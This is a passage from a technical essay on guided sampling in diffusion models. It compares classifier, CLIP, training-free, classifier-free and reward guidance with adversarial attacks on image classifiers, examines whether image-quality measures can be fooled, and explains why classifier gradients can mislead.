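| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

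Between scales 1 and 10, precision rises and recall falls for both generators. A generator trained with labels already models $p(x \mid y)$, so in theory guiding it at scale $w$ targets the same density as guiding an unlabelled generator at scale $w + 1$. In the table, labels help much more than this one-unit difference suggests, since the labelled generator has a better FID without guidance than the unlabelled one has at scale 10.

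### CLIP guidance

To steer towards a sentence instead of a class, Nichol and colleagues put CLIP in the classifier's place when they built GLIDE in 2021. With $c$ as the prompt, the mean of each sampling step becomes

$$\hat\mu = \mu_\theta(x_t \mid c) + w\, \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t} \big( f(x_t, t) \cdot g(c) \big)$$

The gradient comes from the image encoder $f$. Nichol and colleagues trained this CLIP model on noisy 64 by 64 pixel images with the usual contrastive loss, to make it noise-aware too.

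Contrastive training gives a reason to treat a similarity as a log-probability, though the two are not the same. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a network with unlimited capacity and data, trained contrastively on noisy images paired with their conditions, has a gradient exactly equal to $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(y \mid x_t)$. CLIP has limited capacity and data, and its similarity is a dot product of two unit vectors, which restricts the functions it can represent.

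Artists had already guided diffusion models with the public CLIP, but because it was never trained on noisy images, they needed extra techniques, such as scoring many altered copies of each image. Nichol and colleagues got results that compared well with theirs without these techniques. Human raters still preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, both for realism and for how well the image matched the caption, and the researchers used it for most of the GLIDE samples they published.

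### Training-free guidance and Tweedie's formula

Training a noise-aware classifier for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels takes more than 200 GPU hours, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), and each new kind of request needs its own classifier. Training-free guidance instead uses an off-the-shelf model as the guide and gives it the generator's estimate of the finished picture rather than the noisy image.

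Tweedie's formula justifies the estimate. The score of the noisy images is an average over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is given $x_t$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Solving for the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} = \hat x_0$$

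One pass through the generator thus yields the average of every picture that $x_t$ could still become. If $\ell(x, y)$ is the guide's loss, for instance $-\log p(y \mid x)$, the guided noise prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\, \sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell\big(\hat x_0(x_t),\, y\big)$$

Each sampling step runs as follows.

1. The generator predicts the noise in $x_t$.
2. Tweedie's formula turns the prediction into $\hat x_0$.
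3. The guide computes its loss on $\hat x_0$.
4. The program differentiates the loss back through the guide to $\hat x_0$, and from there back through the generator to $x_t$.
5. The sampler takes its usual step with $\hat\epsilon$ in place of the predicted noise.

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 4 is the guide's input gradient at $\hat x_0$ multiplied by the derivative of $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$. A second-order version of Tweedie's formula, which *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) sets out, relates that derivative to the spread of the possible pictures:

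$$\frac{\partial \hat x_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t^2}\, \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]$$

The covariance is large along features that $x_t$ does not yet determine and close to zero along features it already determines. An ideal generator therefore keeps the part of the guide's gradient that distinguishes between plausible images and damps the rest. This filtering requires a backward pass through the generator at every step. A method called MPGD avoids that pass by differentiating only as far as $\hat x_0$, and uses an autoencoder to keep the result close to realistic images.

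Ma and colleagues guided image generation on ImageNet with an off-the-shelf ResNet and compared two choices of input to it. Over 10,000 generated images, the FID was 8.61 when the ResNet received the noisy image and 7.17 when it received $\hat x_0$. Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier gave 8.27 in the same test.

*ExpertGen* (Shi and Fu, 2025) guides a text-to-image generator with off-the-shelf models that recognise faces, estimate age, detect facial attributes and divide a face into regions. It sharpens the early estimates of the final picture by using a consistency model, a generator trained to go from any noise level to a clean picture in one step. It also uses only the text prompt in the first steps and clips large gradients. Cosine similarity to the target person's face reached 0.594, against 0.181 for an earlier training-free method, and the average error in age fell from 6.1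 years to 1.8. Face-analysis models also produced these scores, so the pictures may match their targets less well to a human eye than the scores suggest.

Training-free guidance has spread beyond pictures of people. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) applied it to designing crystals, and *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) applied it to planning. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) uses a learned critic as the guide, which is a network that estimates how good an action is.

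### The average inside the loss

Bayes' rule asks for $p_t(y \mid x_t)$, and this is the average of $p(y \mid x_0)$ over the clean pictures that $x_t$ could become. An exact method would have the guide score each of those pictures and then average the results. Training-free guidance averages the pictures and has the guide score the average once:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[ e^{-\ell(x_0, y)} \,\big|\, x_t \big]}_{\text{exact}} \qquad \underbrace{\nabla_{x_t} \log e^{-\ell(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t],\, y)}}_{\text{training-free}}$$

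The training-free gradient can be far from the exact one, even for an image with a single pixel. Suppose the pixel is black ($-1$) or white ($+1$) with equal probability, and the request is "white". The guide's probability that a pixel with value $x$ is white is $1/(1 + e^{-10x})$, so it classifies both colours correctly with more than 99.99% confidence. When $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and the noisy pixel is $x_t = 0$, black and white are equally likely, and the exact gradient is 1.41. Tweedie's estimate is 0, a mid-grey that never occurs in the data, and the training-free gradient is 7.07, five times the exact value.

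Changing the 10 in the guide's formula to 100 hardly affects the guide's outputs for black and white or the exact gradient, but it raises the training-free gradient to 71. The training-free gradient depends on the guide's slope at grey, and a guide trained only on black and white pixels could have any slope there, including one that points towards black.

Lu and colleagues gave a general proof that the training-free gradient is not the exact one. Shen and colleagues argue that scoring several pictures scattered at random around $\hat x_0$ and averaging the results fixes this in one dimension but fails for images. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie on a thin shell around the centre, and the pictures that $x_t$ could really become are unlikely to be on it. They instead justify training-free guidance as optimisation. Under smoothness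 assumptions, they guarantee only that each gradient step lowers the guide's loss once little noise remains.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans removed the separate guide by using Bayes' rule in the other direction. If a generator can predict noise both with and without the request, the two predictions together imply a classifier, because $p(y \mid x_t)$ is proportional to $p(x_t \mid y) / p(x_t)$. The gradient of its log-probability is the difference of two scores:

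$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(y \mid x_t) = -\frac{1}{\sigma_t} \big( \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big)$$

Substituting this into the guidance formula gives

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\, \big( \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \big)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger $w$ extrapolates past it, away from the unconditional one. One network can make both predictions because training replaces the label or caption with an empty one for a random share of the examples, typically 10–20% according to *Generative Models* (2026). Ho and Salimans found that 10% and 20% worked about equally well and 50% worked worse. Each sampling step needs two passes through the generator and no derivative with respect to the pixels.

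Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. FID improved from 7.27 at $w = 1$ to 2.43 at $w = 1.3$ (0.3 in their notation, which counts the scale from zero), then worsened to 21.53 at $w = 5$. The Inception Score, which does not penalise repetition within a class, rose from 82 to 158 to 421 at the same three scales. Strong guidance also saturated the colours, a side effect that *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) still lists alongside lost variety.

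Classifier-free guidance is now the standard form. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this type of guidance crucial to the success of diffusion models, which they describe as the dominant approach to generating images, audio and video. *DiverAge* (2026), a paper on changing the apparent age of faces, names classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance as the two most common forms. Both require training on the kind of request they handle, so off-the-shelf guides are left with requests that the generator was not trained to take, such as a request to depict a particular person.

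### Guidance by a reward

A guide can also return an unbounded number $r(x)$, as a reward model does. The target density then becomes

$$\tilde p(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{w\, r(x)}$$

and choosing $r(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ recovers $p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w$. Lu and colleagues worked out what the sampler has to add at each noise level to draw from this density:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \tilde p_t(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\big[ e^{w\, r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t \big]$$

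The expectation again covers every clean picture that $x_t$ could become, and computing it exactly is not feasible for images. The training-free substitute, $w\, \nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat x_0)$, needs no training beyond that of the reward model. *FreeDoM* (2023) is an early method of this type that uses an energy, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

Another substitute is a network that learns to predict the reward from the noisy image. If it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the average reward, which is never higher than the logarithm of the average exponential. For example, if $x_t$ has a 10% chance of becoming a picture with reward 10 and otherwise leads to reward 0, the average reward is 1, but the exact formula gives 7.7 at $w = 1$. The network therefore undervalues noisy images that lead to a high reward only occasionally.

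Lu and colleagues avoided both errors with a contrastive loss. They take $K$ clean images with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, add noise to each, and train a network $f$ whose outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$ on the noisy images should reproduce the relative rewards:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{w r_i}}{\sum_j e^{w r_j}}\, \log \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

As $K$ grows, the gradient of the best possible $f$ approaches the exact term. For class labels on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Lu and colleagues reached an FID of 4.74, close to the 4.59 of classifier guidance. They also used the method to guide images towards red, green or blue, with a separate network for each colour.

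*Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trains a guidance network for text-to-image models. It also rewrites the exact guidance term as a reward-weighted average over clean pictures, which can be estimated by sampling. In *REPA-G* (2026), the reward is the similarity between a picture's pretrained visual features and those of a reference image.

The exact formula also shows an error in ordinary guidance that better classifiers cannot remove. For the density $p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w$, the correct term is $\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[\,p(y \mid x_0)^w \mid x_t]$. Classifier guidance instead adds $w\, \nabla \log \mathbb{E}[\,p(y \mid x_0) \mid x_t]$, with the power outside the average, and the two generally differ unless $w = 1$. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two classes that do not overlap. Every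 clean image then has a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for the requested class, so raising it to a positive power changes nothing and the target density is the same for every positive $w$. Guided samples still shift as $w$ rises, towards the edge of the requested class furthest from the other class.

The same paper proves that a large enough $w$ can push samples out of the region where the data lies, however small the error in the generator's scores. Pfrommer and colleagues solved a different simplified model, in which the unconditional prediction is much cruder than the conditional one. In that model, guidance multiplies by $w$ the features that distinguish a request from the overall average. It also concentrates samples around the picture that the sampler would produce from a starting image of all zeros. Pfrommer and colleagues observed both effects in large pretrained image generators,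 though the concentration was limited.

### The guidance update beside the attack update

A targeted attack by projected gradient descent and a step of classifier guidance can now stand side by side. Let $c$ be the target class in both, and let the attacker's loss be $-\log p(c \mid x)$, so that lowering the loss means raising the log-probability:

$$\text{attack:} \quad x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big( x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big( \nabla_{x^k} \log p(c \mid x^k) \big) \Big)$$

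$$\text{guidance:} \quad x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + w\, \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) + \Sigma^{1/2} z$$

Here $z$ is fresh random noise. Both updates move the image along the input gradient of the log-probability of $c$.

| | Targeted attack | Classifier guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A photograph of something else, or a random point within the budget around it | Pure noise |
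| Use of the gradient | Only the sign of each entry, times a fixed step $\alpha$ | The full gradient, times $w$ and $\Sigma$ |
| Constraint | Projection $\Pi$ back into the perturbation budget | The generator's mean $\mu_\theta$ |
| Randomness | At most in the starting point | New noise at every step |
| Aim | The classifier answers $c$ while the picture still shows something else | The picture shows $c$ |

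An attacker's budget is a hard limit on how far the image can differ from one particular photograph, and within that limit nothing in the attack makes the image realistic. Guidance has no original to stay near, and a colour value may cross the whole brightness range during sampling. The generator restrains guidance by moving the sample at every step towards images that resemble its training data. Raising $w$ strengthens the guide relative to the generator, much as a larger budget gives an attacker more freedom.

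The other forms of guidance change the gradient term. CLIP and reward guidance replace the log-probability with a similarity or a reward, which an attacker could also choose as a target. Training-free guidance multiplies the guide's input gradient by the derivative of $\hat x_0$, which the basic attack does not include. Classifier-free guidance has no input gradient, which is why Ho and Salimans said that, unlike classifier guidance, it cannot be an attack on an image classifier.

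The two aims in the table are opposites, but neither appears in the formulas. The attack relies on its budget to preserve the original content, while guidance relies on the generator to make $p(c \mid x)$ hard to raise without drawing $c$.

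## Is guided sampling an adversarial attack on the guide?

Ho and Salimans suspected that guided sampling might be an adversarial attack on the guide, and this was one of their reasons for developing classifier-free guidance.

1. Classifier guidance moves the image along a classifier's input gradient at every sampling step.
2. Attackers make adversarial examples by moving images along the same gradient.
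3. FID and the Inception Score, on which classifier guidance did well, both depend on an image classifier.
4. Classifier guidance may therefore do well on them because it fools classifiers, whatever its images look like.

The first and third premises are facts about how the methods work. The second premise describes attacks that involve no generator, and a generator may change what the gradient can do. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise. The guide and Inception are separate networks, so images that fool the guide improve the measures only if the effect transfers to Inception.

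Ho and Salimans had a related worry about GANs, generators that learn by trying to fool a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Following a classifier's gradient resembles GAN training, and GANs were already known for good FID and Inception Scores. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) also finds that many techniques in earlier GANs are a hidden form of classifier guidance. In one design, the second network compares an image vector with a class vector, much as CLIP compares an image with a text. GANs' good scores are therefore open to the same doubt as those of classifier guidance, and cannot settle it.

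### Three claims that can come apart

*Generative Models* calls the classifier's term in the guidance formula the "adversarial gradient" whether or not it fools anything. This usage merges three claims. The first is that an image fools the guide, meaning it gets a high score without the requested content. The second is that a set of images fools the measure, meaning that FID, for example, improves while the images become no more realistic or varied. The third is that the pictures are worse, meaning people find them less realistic or less faithful to the request.

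The guide and the quality measure can fail separately. Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier at guidance scale 1 to guide a generator trained without class labels. The classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50% in pictures that did not show it, but FID correctly got worse.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, showed how far an attacker can fool the Inception Score and FID without a guide. To raise the Inception Score, they started from random noise and took 100 gradient steps towards an image that Inception assigns to a randomly chosen ImageNet class. To lower FID, they adjusted noise images until Inception's features for each one matched those for a real photograph. They also worsened the scores of real photographs by changing them by at most 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

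| Images | Inception Score | FID against ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 250.74 | 0.00 |
| The same photographs, changed by at most 0.01 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Noise images optimised for the measure | 136.82 | 1.05 |

The images in the bottom row still look like noise, which confirms that the weakness described in the third premise is real. However, the attack followed Inception's own gradient without a generator to constrain it, whereas classifier guidance uses a generator and follows the gradient of a different network.

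A measure can also become misleading while the images improve. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained an ImageNet generator to minimise FID directly. Its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81, which is better than the 1.68 that real photographs from ImageNet's validation set achieve. The images did look better, but versions trained on the features of newer networks produced objects with better structure, even though their FIDs were as high as 7.71. When people compared images from the team's most preferred generator with real photographs, they chose the photographs more often. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this kind of gain "Fréchet hacking" because it exploits what a fixed network does not detect.

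### What the generator does to the guide's gradient

A calculation can test the second premise. Suppose an image has two independent features. The first is visible and has a variance of 1 across the data. The second is invisible and has a variance of 0.0001, so its standard deviation is 0.01. Let the guide's score be linear with gradient $g = (1, 100)$, which makes it 100 times as sensitive to the invisible feature as to the visible one.

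Plain gradient ascent moves the image by $\eta\,(1, 100)$ for some step size $\eta$. The score rises by

$$g \cdot \eta g = \eta\,(1 + 10{,}000)$$

and 99.99% of that gain comes from the invisible feature.

Exact guidance samples from $p(x)\,e^{w\, g \cdot x}$ instead. If the features follow a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, this is again a normal distribution, with the same covariance and with its mean shifted by $w \Sigma g$. (The formula is a special case of one in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) for quadratic rewards.) Here the shift is

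$$w\,\Sigma g = w\,(1 \times 1,\; 0.0001 \times 100) = w\,(1,\; 0.01)$$

and the average score rises by $w\,(1 + 1)$, half of it from each feature. The two methods can be compared at the same gain of 2:

| Method | Change in visible feature | Change in invisible feature | Share of gain from invisible feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 99.99% |
| Exact guidance, $w = 1$ | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |

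Raising the guide's score takes 5,000 times as much visible change with the generator as without it. The generator limits the attack but doesn't eliminate it, because half of the gain in score still comes from changes nobody can see.

The restraint comes from the derivative of $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$. Training-free guidance is exact for normally distributed data and a linear guide, so in that case its formula gives the correct gradient at each noise level. At $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the derivative multiplies the visible part of the gradient by 0.71 and the invisible part by 0.00014, which turns $(1, 100)$ into $(0.71, 0.014)$. Near the end of sampling, at $\alpha_t = 0.9999$, the same gradient becomes $(1, 50)$. The generator therefore filters out fine detail while the image is noisy but lets much of it through near the end.

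How much protection this gives depends on the guide. With a gradient of $(1, 10)$, the invisible feature's share drops to 1% under exact guidance but is still 99% under plain ascent. Robust classifier guidance aims for this kind of change by using an adversarially trained guide. With a gradient of $(1, 1000)$, the share is 99% even under exact guidance.

The source of the gradient $(1, 100)$ also matters. Suppose two classes have these same variances, and their averages differ by 1 in the visible feature and by 0.01 in the invisible one. The most accurate possible classifier then has exactly this gradient for its log-odds, and exact guidance at $w = 1$ turns images of one class into images of the other, with both features changing as they do in real data. This doesn't fool the guide, even though half of the gain is invisible. If the guide's sensitivity to the second feature is instead an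 artifact of its training, the shift is the same but half of the gain is spurious. The generator models how the features vary in the data, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. A large $w$ causes problems in both, because $w = 10$ moves each feature by ten of its standard deviations.

If the invisible feature does not vary in the data at all, exact guidance cannot change it. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this, assuming that all the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of pixel space, roughly as a sheet of paper lies in a room. If the guide's gradient points straight out of the subspace and the sampler adds it directly, the samples leave the subspace, even though the generator keeps pulling them back. If the sampler first backpropagates the gradient through the generator's estimate of the clean image, the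 guidance stays inside the subspace, however the data are distributed within it. This protects against changes in directions in which real images never vary, but not against changes to non-robust features, which do vary in real photographs.

Practical guidance pushes samples harder than exact guidance does. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, studied normally distributed data with a simple reward, minus the squared distance to a target point. Practical methods estimate the average in the exact guidance formula from a few samples, often just one. In a direction where the product of the guidance scale and the data's variance is 2, their formulas show that exact guidance moves the mean 80% of the way to the target and leaves 20% of the variance, while the one-sample version moves the mean 128% of the way and leaves 1.8% of the variance. They also proved that using more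 samples changes the outcome only slowly. This reward has no hidden weaknesses to exploit, so over-optimised, repetitive images don't prove that sampling has attacked the guide. The gap should be smallest under weak guidance, because *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that for small guidance strengths the exact correction reduces to the gradient of the expected reward.

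Guidance can also serve as a deliberate attack. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient to produce images that classifiers mislabel, so using a generator does not guarantee protection against adversarial examples. The attack succeeded more often as the guidance scale rose, but the images became less realistic when the scale was too high. The paper concludes that adversarial guidance works by the same mechanisms as ordinary guidance.

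### GLIDE's human ratings

In 2021, Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance in GLIDE. They generated images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and varied both guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance gave nearly the best available trade-off between FID and the Inception Score, and between precision and recall. CLIP guidance did better on the CLIP score, raising it much more than classifier-free guidance did at a given FID. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score.

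The scores came from OpenAI's public B/16 model, while the guide was their own larger, noise-aware CLIP model. If their suspicion was right, the adversarial examples must have transferred from the guide to the public model. This is plausible, since half of the guide's training data came from the dataset used to train the public model.

To check, they showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more photorealistic, or which better matched the caption. They first found the scale people liked best for each method, then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

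| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP, scale 2 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free, scale 3 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

An Elo lead of $d$ points means an expected win share of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$, with a tie counting as half a win. By that formula, people would pick classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% of the time for caption match. The CLIP score, however, was higher for CLIP guidance on caption match.

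People would prefer CLIP-guided images to unguided ones 69% of the time for caption match, but only 52% of the time for photorealism. The generator received the caption in all three conditions, so CLIP's gradient added content that people could recognise, which a pure attack on CLIP would not have done.

The ratings show that the CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but not why. The score could disagree with raters without any adversarial examples if it rewarded things people care little about. Raters also compared each method at the guidance scale people liked best, which need not be the scale with the most inflated CLIP scores. To confirm that adversarial examples caused the disagreement, someone would have to show that the extra CLIP score came from changes that people cannot see or do not recognise as part of the caption's content.

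### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans answered their own question by removing the classifier. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, classifier-free guidance at a scale of 1.1 improved FID from 1.80 without guidance to 1.55 and raised the Inception Score from 54 to 66. At a scale of 5, the Inception Score reached 260 but FID worsened to 26.22, the same trade-off that classifier guidance produces. At 128 by 128 pixels, their best FID of 2.43 beat the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model.

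The result shows that a sampler can improve on these measures without following a classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance may still get part of its gains by fooling Inception, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

Ho and Salimans also made a stronger claim, that the direction their sampler moves in is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Adding up a function's gradient along a closed loop always gives zero, because the function returns to its starting value. The noise predictions of an unconstrained neural network, and the difference between two such predictions, need not have this property.

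The objection is that this property fails only because the network is imperfect. With exact scores, the sampler would perform classifier guidance with the implicit classifier derived by Bayes' rule from the network's two predictions. As generators improve, their predictions should come closer to this ideal, so the defence should weaken. Even a perfect implicit classifier would use non-robust features. For the two classes in the example above, its gradient on clean images is also $(1, 100)$. An implicit classifier avoids the separate quirks of a second network, but in practice it has the generator's errors, and Ho and Salimans acknowledged that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model is not guaranteed to be accurate.

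*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) compared classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance on two narrow clusters of numbers, one around −1 and one around +1. Strong guidance of either kind bent the sampling paths away from the boundary between the classes. With classifier guidance, the outcome depended largely on the classifier. When a linear classifier replaced a nonlinear one, with the same generator and starting noise, many samples at guidance scale 1 ended up in the wrong class. These results support the view that classifier-free guidance behaves like guidance by a classifier. They are weaker evidence that guidance is an adversarial attack, because a sample far from the boundary may be a good example of its class.

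Removing the classifier's gradient does not protect the measures either. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, at scales from 5.5 to 20. The CLIP score and the scores from HPS v2 and ImageReward, two reward models that researchers use as measures, rose with the scale, even where the images had garish colours and visible defects. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to like vivid colours, which leads models trained on human choices to reward saturation. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers built a guidance method that steers away from a weaker prediction, made by blanking out random parts of the prompt. On 3,200 prompts, the new method beat standard guidance 67% of the time on HPS v2. When they raised the scale of standard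 guidance to match the new method's effective strength, the new method won only 47% of the time.

No sampler in that experiment followed the gradient of HPS v2, but its scores were still misleading. The cause was a bias that any sampler can trigger by making colours brighter, whereas an adversarial example has to be searched for.

Other measures may not agree with these. Lee and Kim (2026) report in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* that raising the classifier-free scale in Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves ImageReward but steadily worsens FID against MS-COCO. They found a similar conflict when the sampler takes more steps, and traced it to the content of the images. Two thirds of the rise in FID lay along a single direction in Inception's features, from cluttered scenes towards simple pictures of one object. A worse FID can therefore reflect a difference in composition from the reference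 photographs, and is not by itself evidence of worse pictures.

Some researchers now use the implicit classifier to check a separate one. *DocVCE* (2025) edits images of documents to show what would have changed a classifier's decision, and reports that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples. To counter this, it compares the classifier's gradient with the implicit classifier's gradient in each patch, and sets the former to zero wherever the angle between them is too large. This helps to the extent that errors in the two gradients point in different directions.

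## Why guides trained on clean images give misleading gradients

An accurate classifier can be a poor guide, because guidance uses the gradient of the classifier's output and ordinary training does little to control that gradient. How much training constrains the gradient depends on which output the sampler differentiates.

### One function added to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved that a classifier's predictions do not determine the gradients of its logits. Take any classifier and add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The probability of class $c$ becomes

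$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = p(c \mid x)$$

so every prediction and every loss stays the same. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. If $g(x) = v \cdot x$, where $v$ is a picture of a cat multiplied by a large number, the gradient of every logit looks like the cat, including the logit for "goldfinch".

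*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. The researchers altered the network without changing its probabilities, then drew heatmaps of the image regions that mattered most to its answers. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

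Classifier guidance avoids this problem because it differentiates the log-probability:

$$\nabla S_c + \nabla g - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\,(\nabla S_k + \nabla g) = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, \nabla S_k$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the sum removes exactly one $\nabla g$ and the added function disappears.

Some other forms of guidance lack this protection. CLIP guidance, for example, uses the gradient of the similarity between image and text, without a softmax. Adding a function of the image to all of that image's similarities doesn't change the half of CLIP's training loss that compares different texts for the same image. It does change the half that compares different images for the same text, so only that half limits the problem.

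Ma and colleagues gave up the cancellation on purpose. Their sampler follows the gradient of

$$\tau_1 S_y(x) - \log \sum_k e^{\tau_2 S_k(x)}$$

which is the log-probability when $\tau_1 = \tau_2 = 1$. Adding $g$ to every logit now leaves $(\tau_1 - \tau_2) \nabla g$ behind. Lowering $\tau_2$ from 1 to 0.5 lets half of the arbitrary gradient through, yet it improved FID on ImageNet from 6.20 to 5.27. In that network, the part of the logit gradient that the loss does not constrain seems to have been useful.

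A logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised density of images in its class. Its gradient is then the score of that density, which is the quantity a diffusion model learns. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that ordinary training happens to bring this implicit density close to the real one. To test this, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that pulled the implicit density towards the data or pushed it away. They then started from random images, followed the gradient to raise the logit of a class, and had an independently trained classifier label the results.

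| Training | Test accuracy | Climbed images that the second classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The last network classifies more accurately than the third, but its gradients are far worse at producing the requested class. None of the images looked realistic. The test used gradients to increase logits, so it is only indirect evidence about guidance that uses log-probabilities.

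### Accurate probabilities with wrong slopes

A small high-frequency ripple can still distort gradients of the log-probability. When Srinivas and Fleuret add the ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, the absolute changes to the gradient's entries can add up to $m \epsilon D$, where $D$ is the number of inputs. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $m = 1{,}000$ and a 224 by 224 colour image, each entry can change by 1 and the absolute changes can total 150,528. They also point out that a confident classifier's loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so a small irregularity can outweigh the real signal.

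*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that, for almost any data in which the label of some images is uncertain, small ripples in a classifier's probabilities can make its gradient wrong. The proof multiplies the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, on part of the image space, by $1 + \delta_n \sin(n x_1)$, where $x_1$ is one input value. As $n$ grows and $\delta_n$ shrinks, the classifier's probabilities converge to the true ones, but its gradient does not converge to the true gradient.

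They simulated this with 50 input values. When $\delta_n = 1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the guidance gradient stayed at about 0.343. When $\delta_n = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still fell tenfold, but the gradient's error rose from about 4 to about 300.

If a classifier has no ripples, a small divergence does limit its gradient error. Sahu and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probability obey the same bounds as those of the true log-probability. A divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ then guarantees a squared gradient error of at most roughly $d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Making the divergence 100 times smaller therefore lowers this bound only tenfold, and they prove that no better rate is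 possible in general. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy all the conditions.

The effect also appeared in trained networks. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy MNIST digits. The classifiers differed only in their activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers. The one with smooth functions reached 86.7% accuracy with a loss of 0.4013, and the one with kinked functions reached 86.1% with a loss of 0.4018. The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients, and an independent classifier recognised more of the digits generated with its guidance. Both classifiers were noise-aware, so training on noise had not removed the difference.

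### How noise smooths a loss

Shen and colleagues explain the usual advantage of noise-aware guides with a bound on the slope. Let $\ell$ be a loss whose absolute value never exceeds $C$, and average it over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ around each image:

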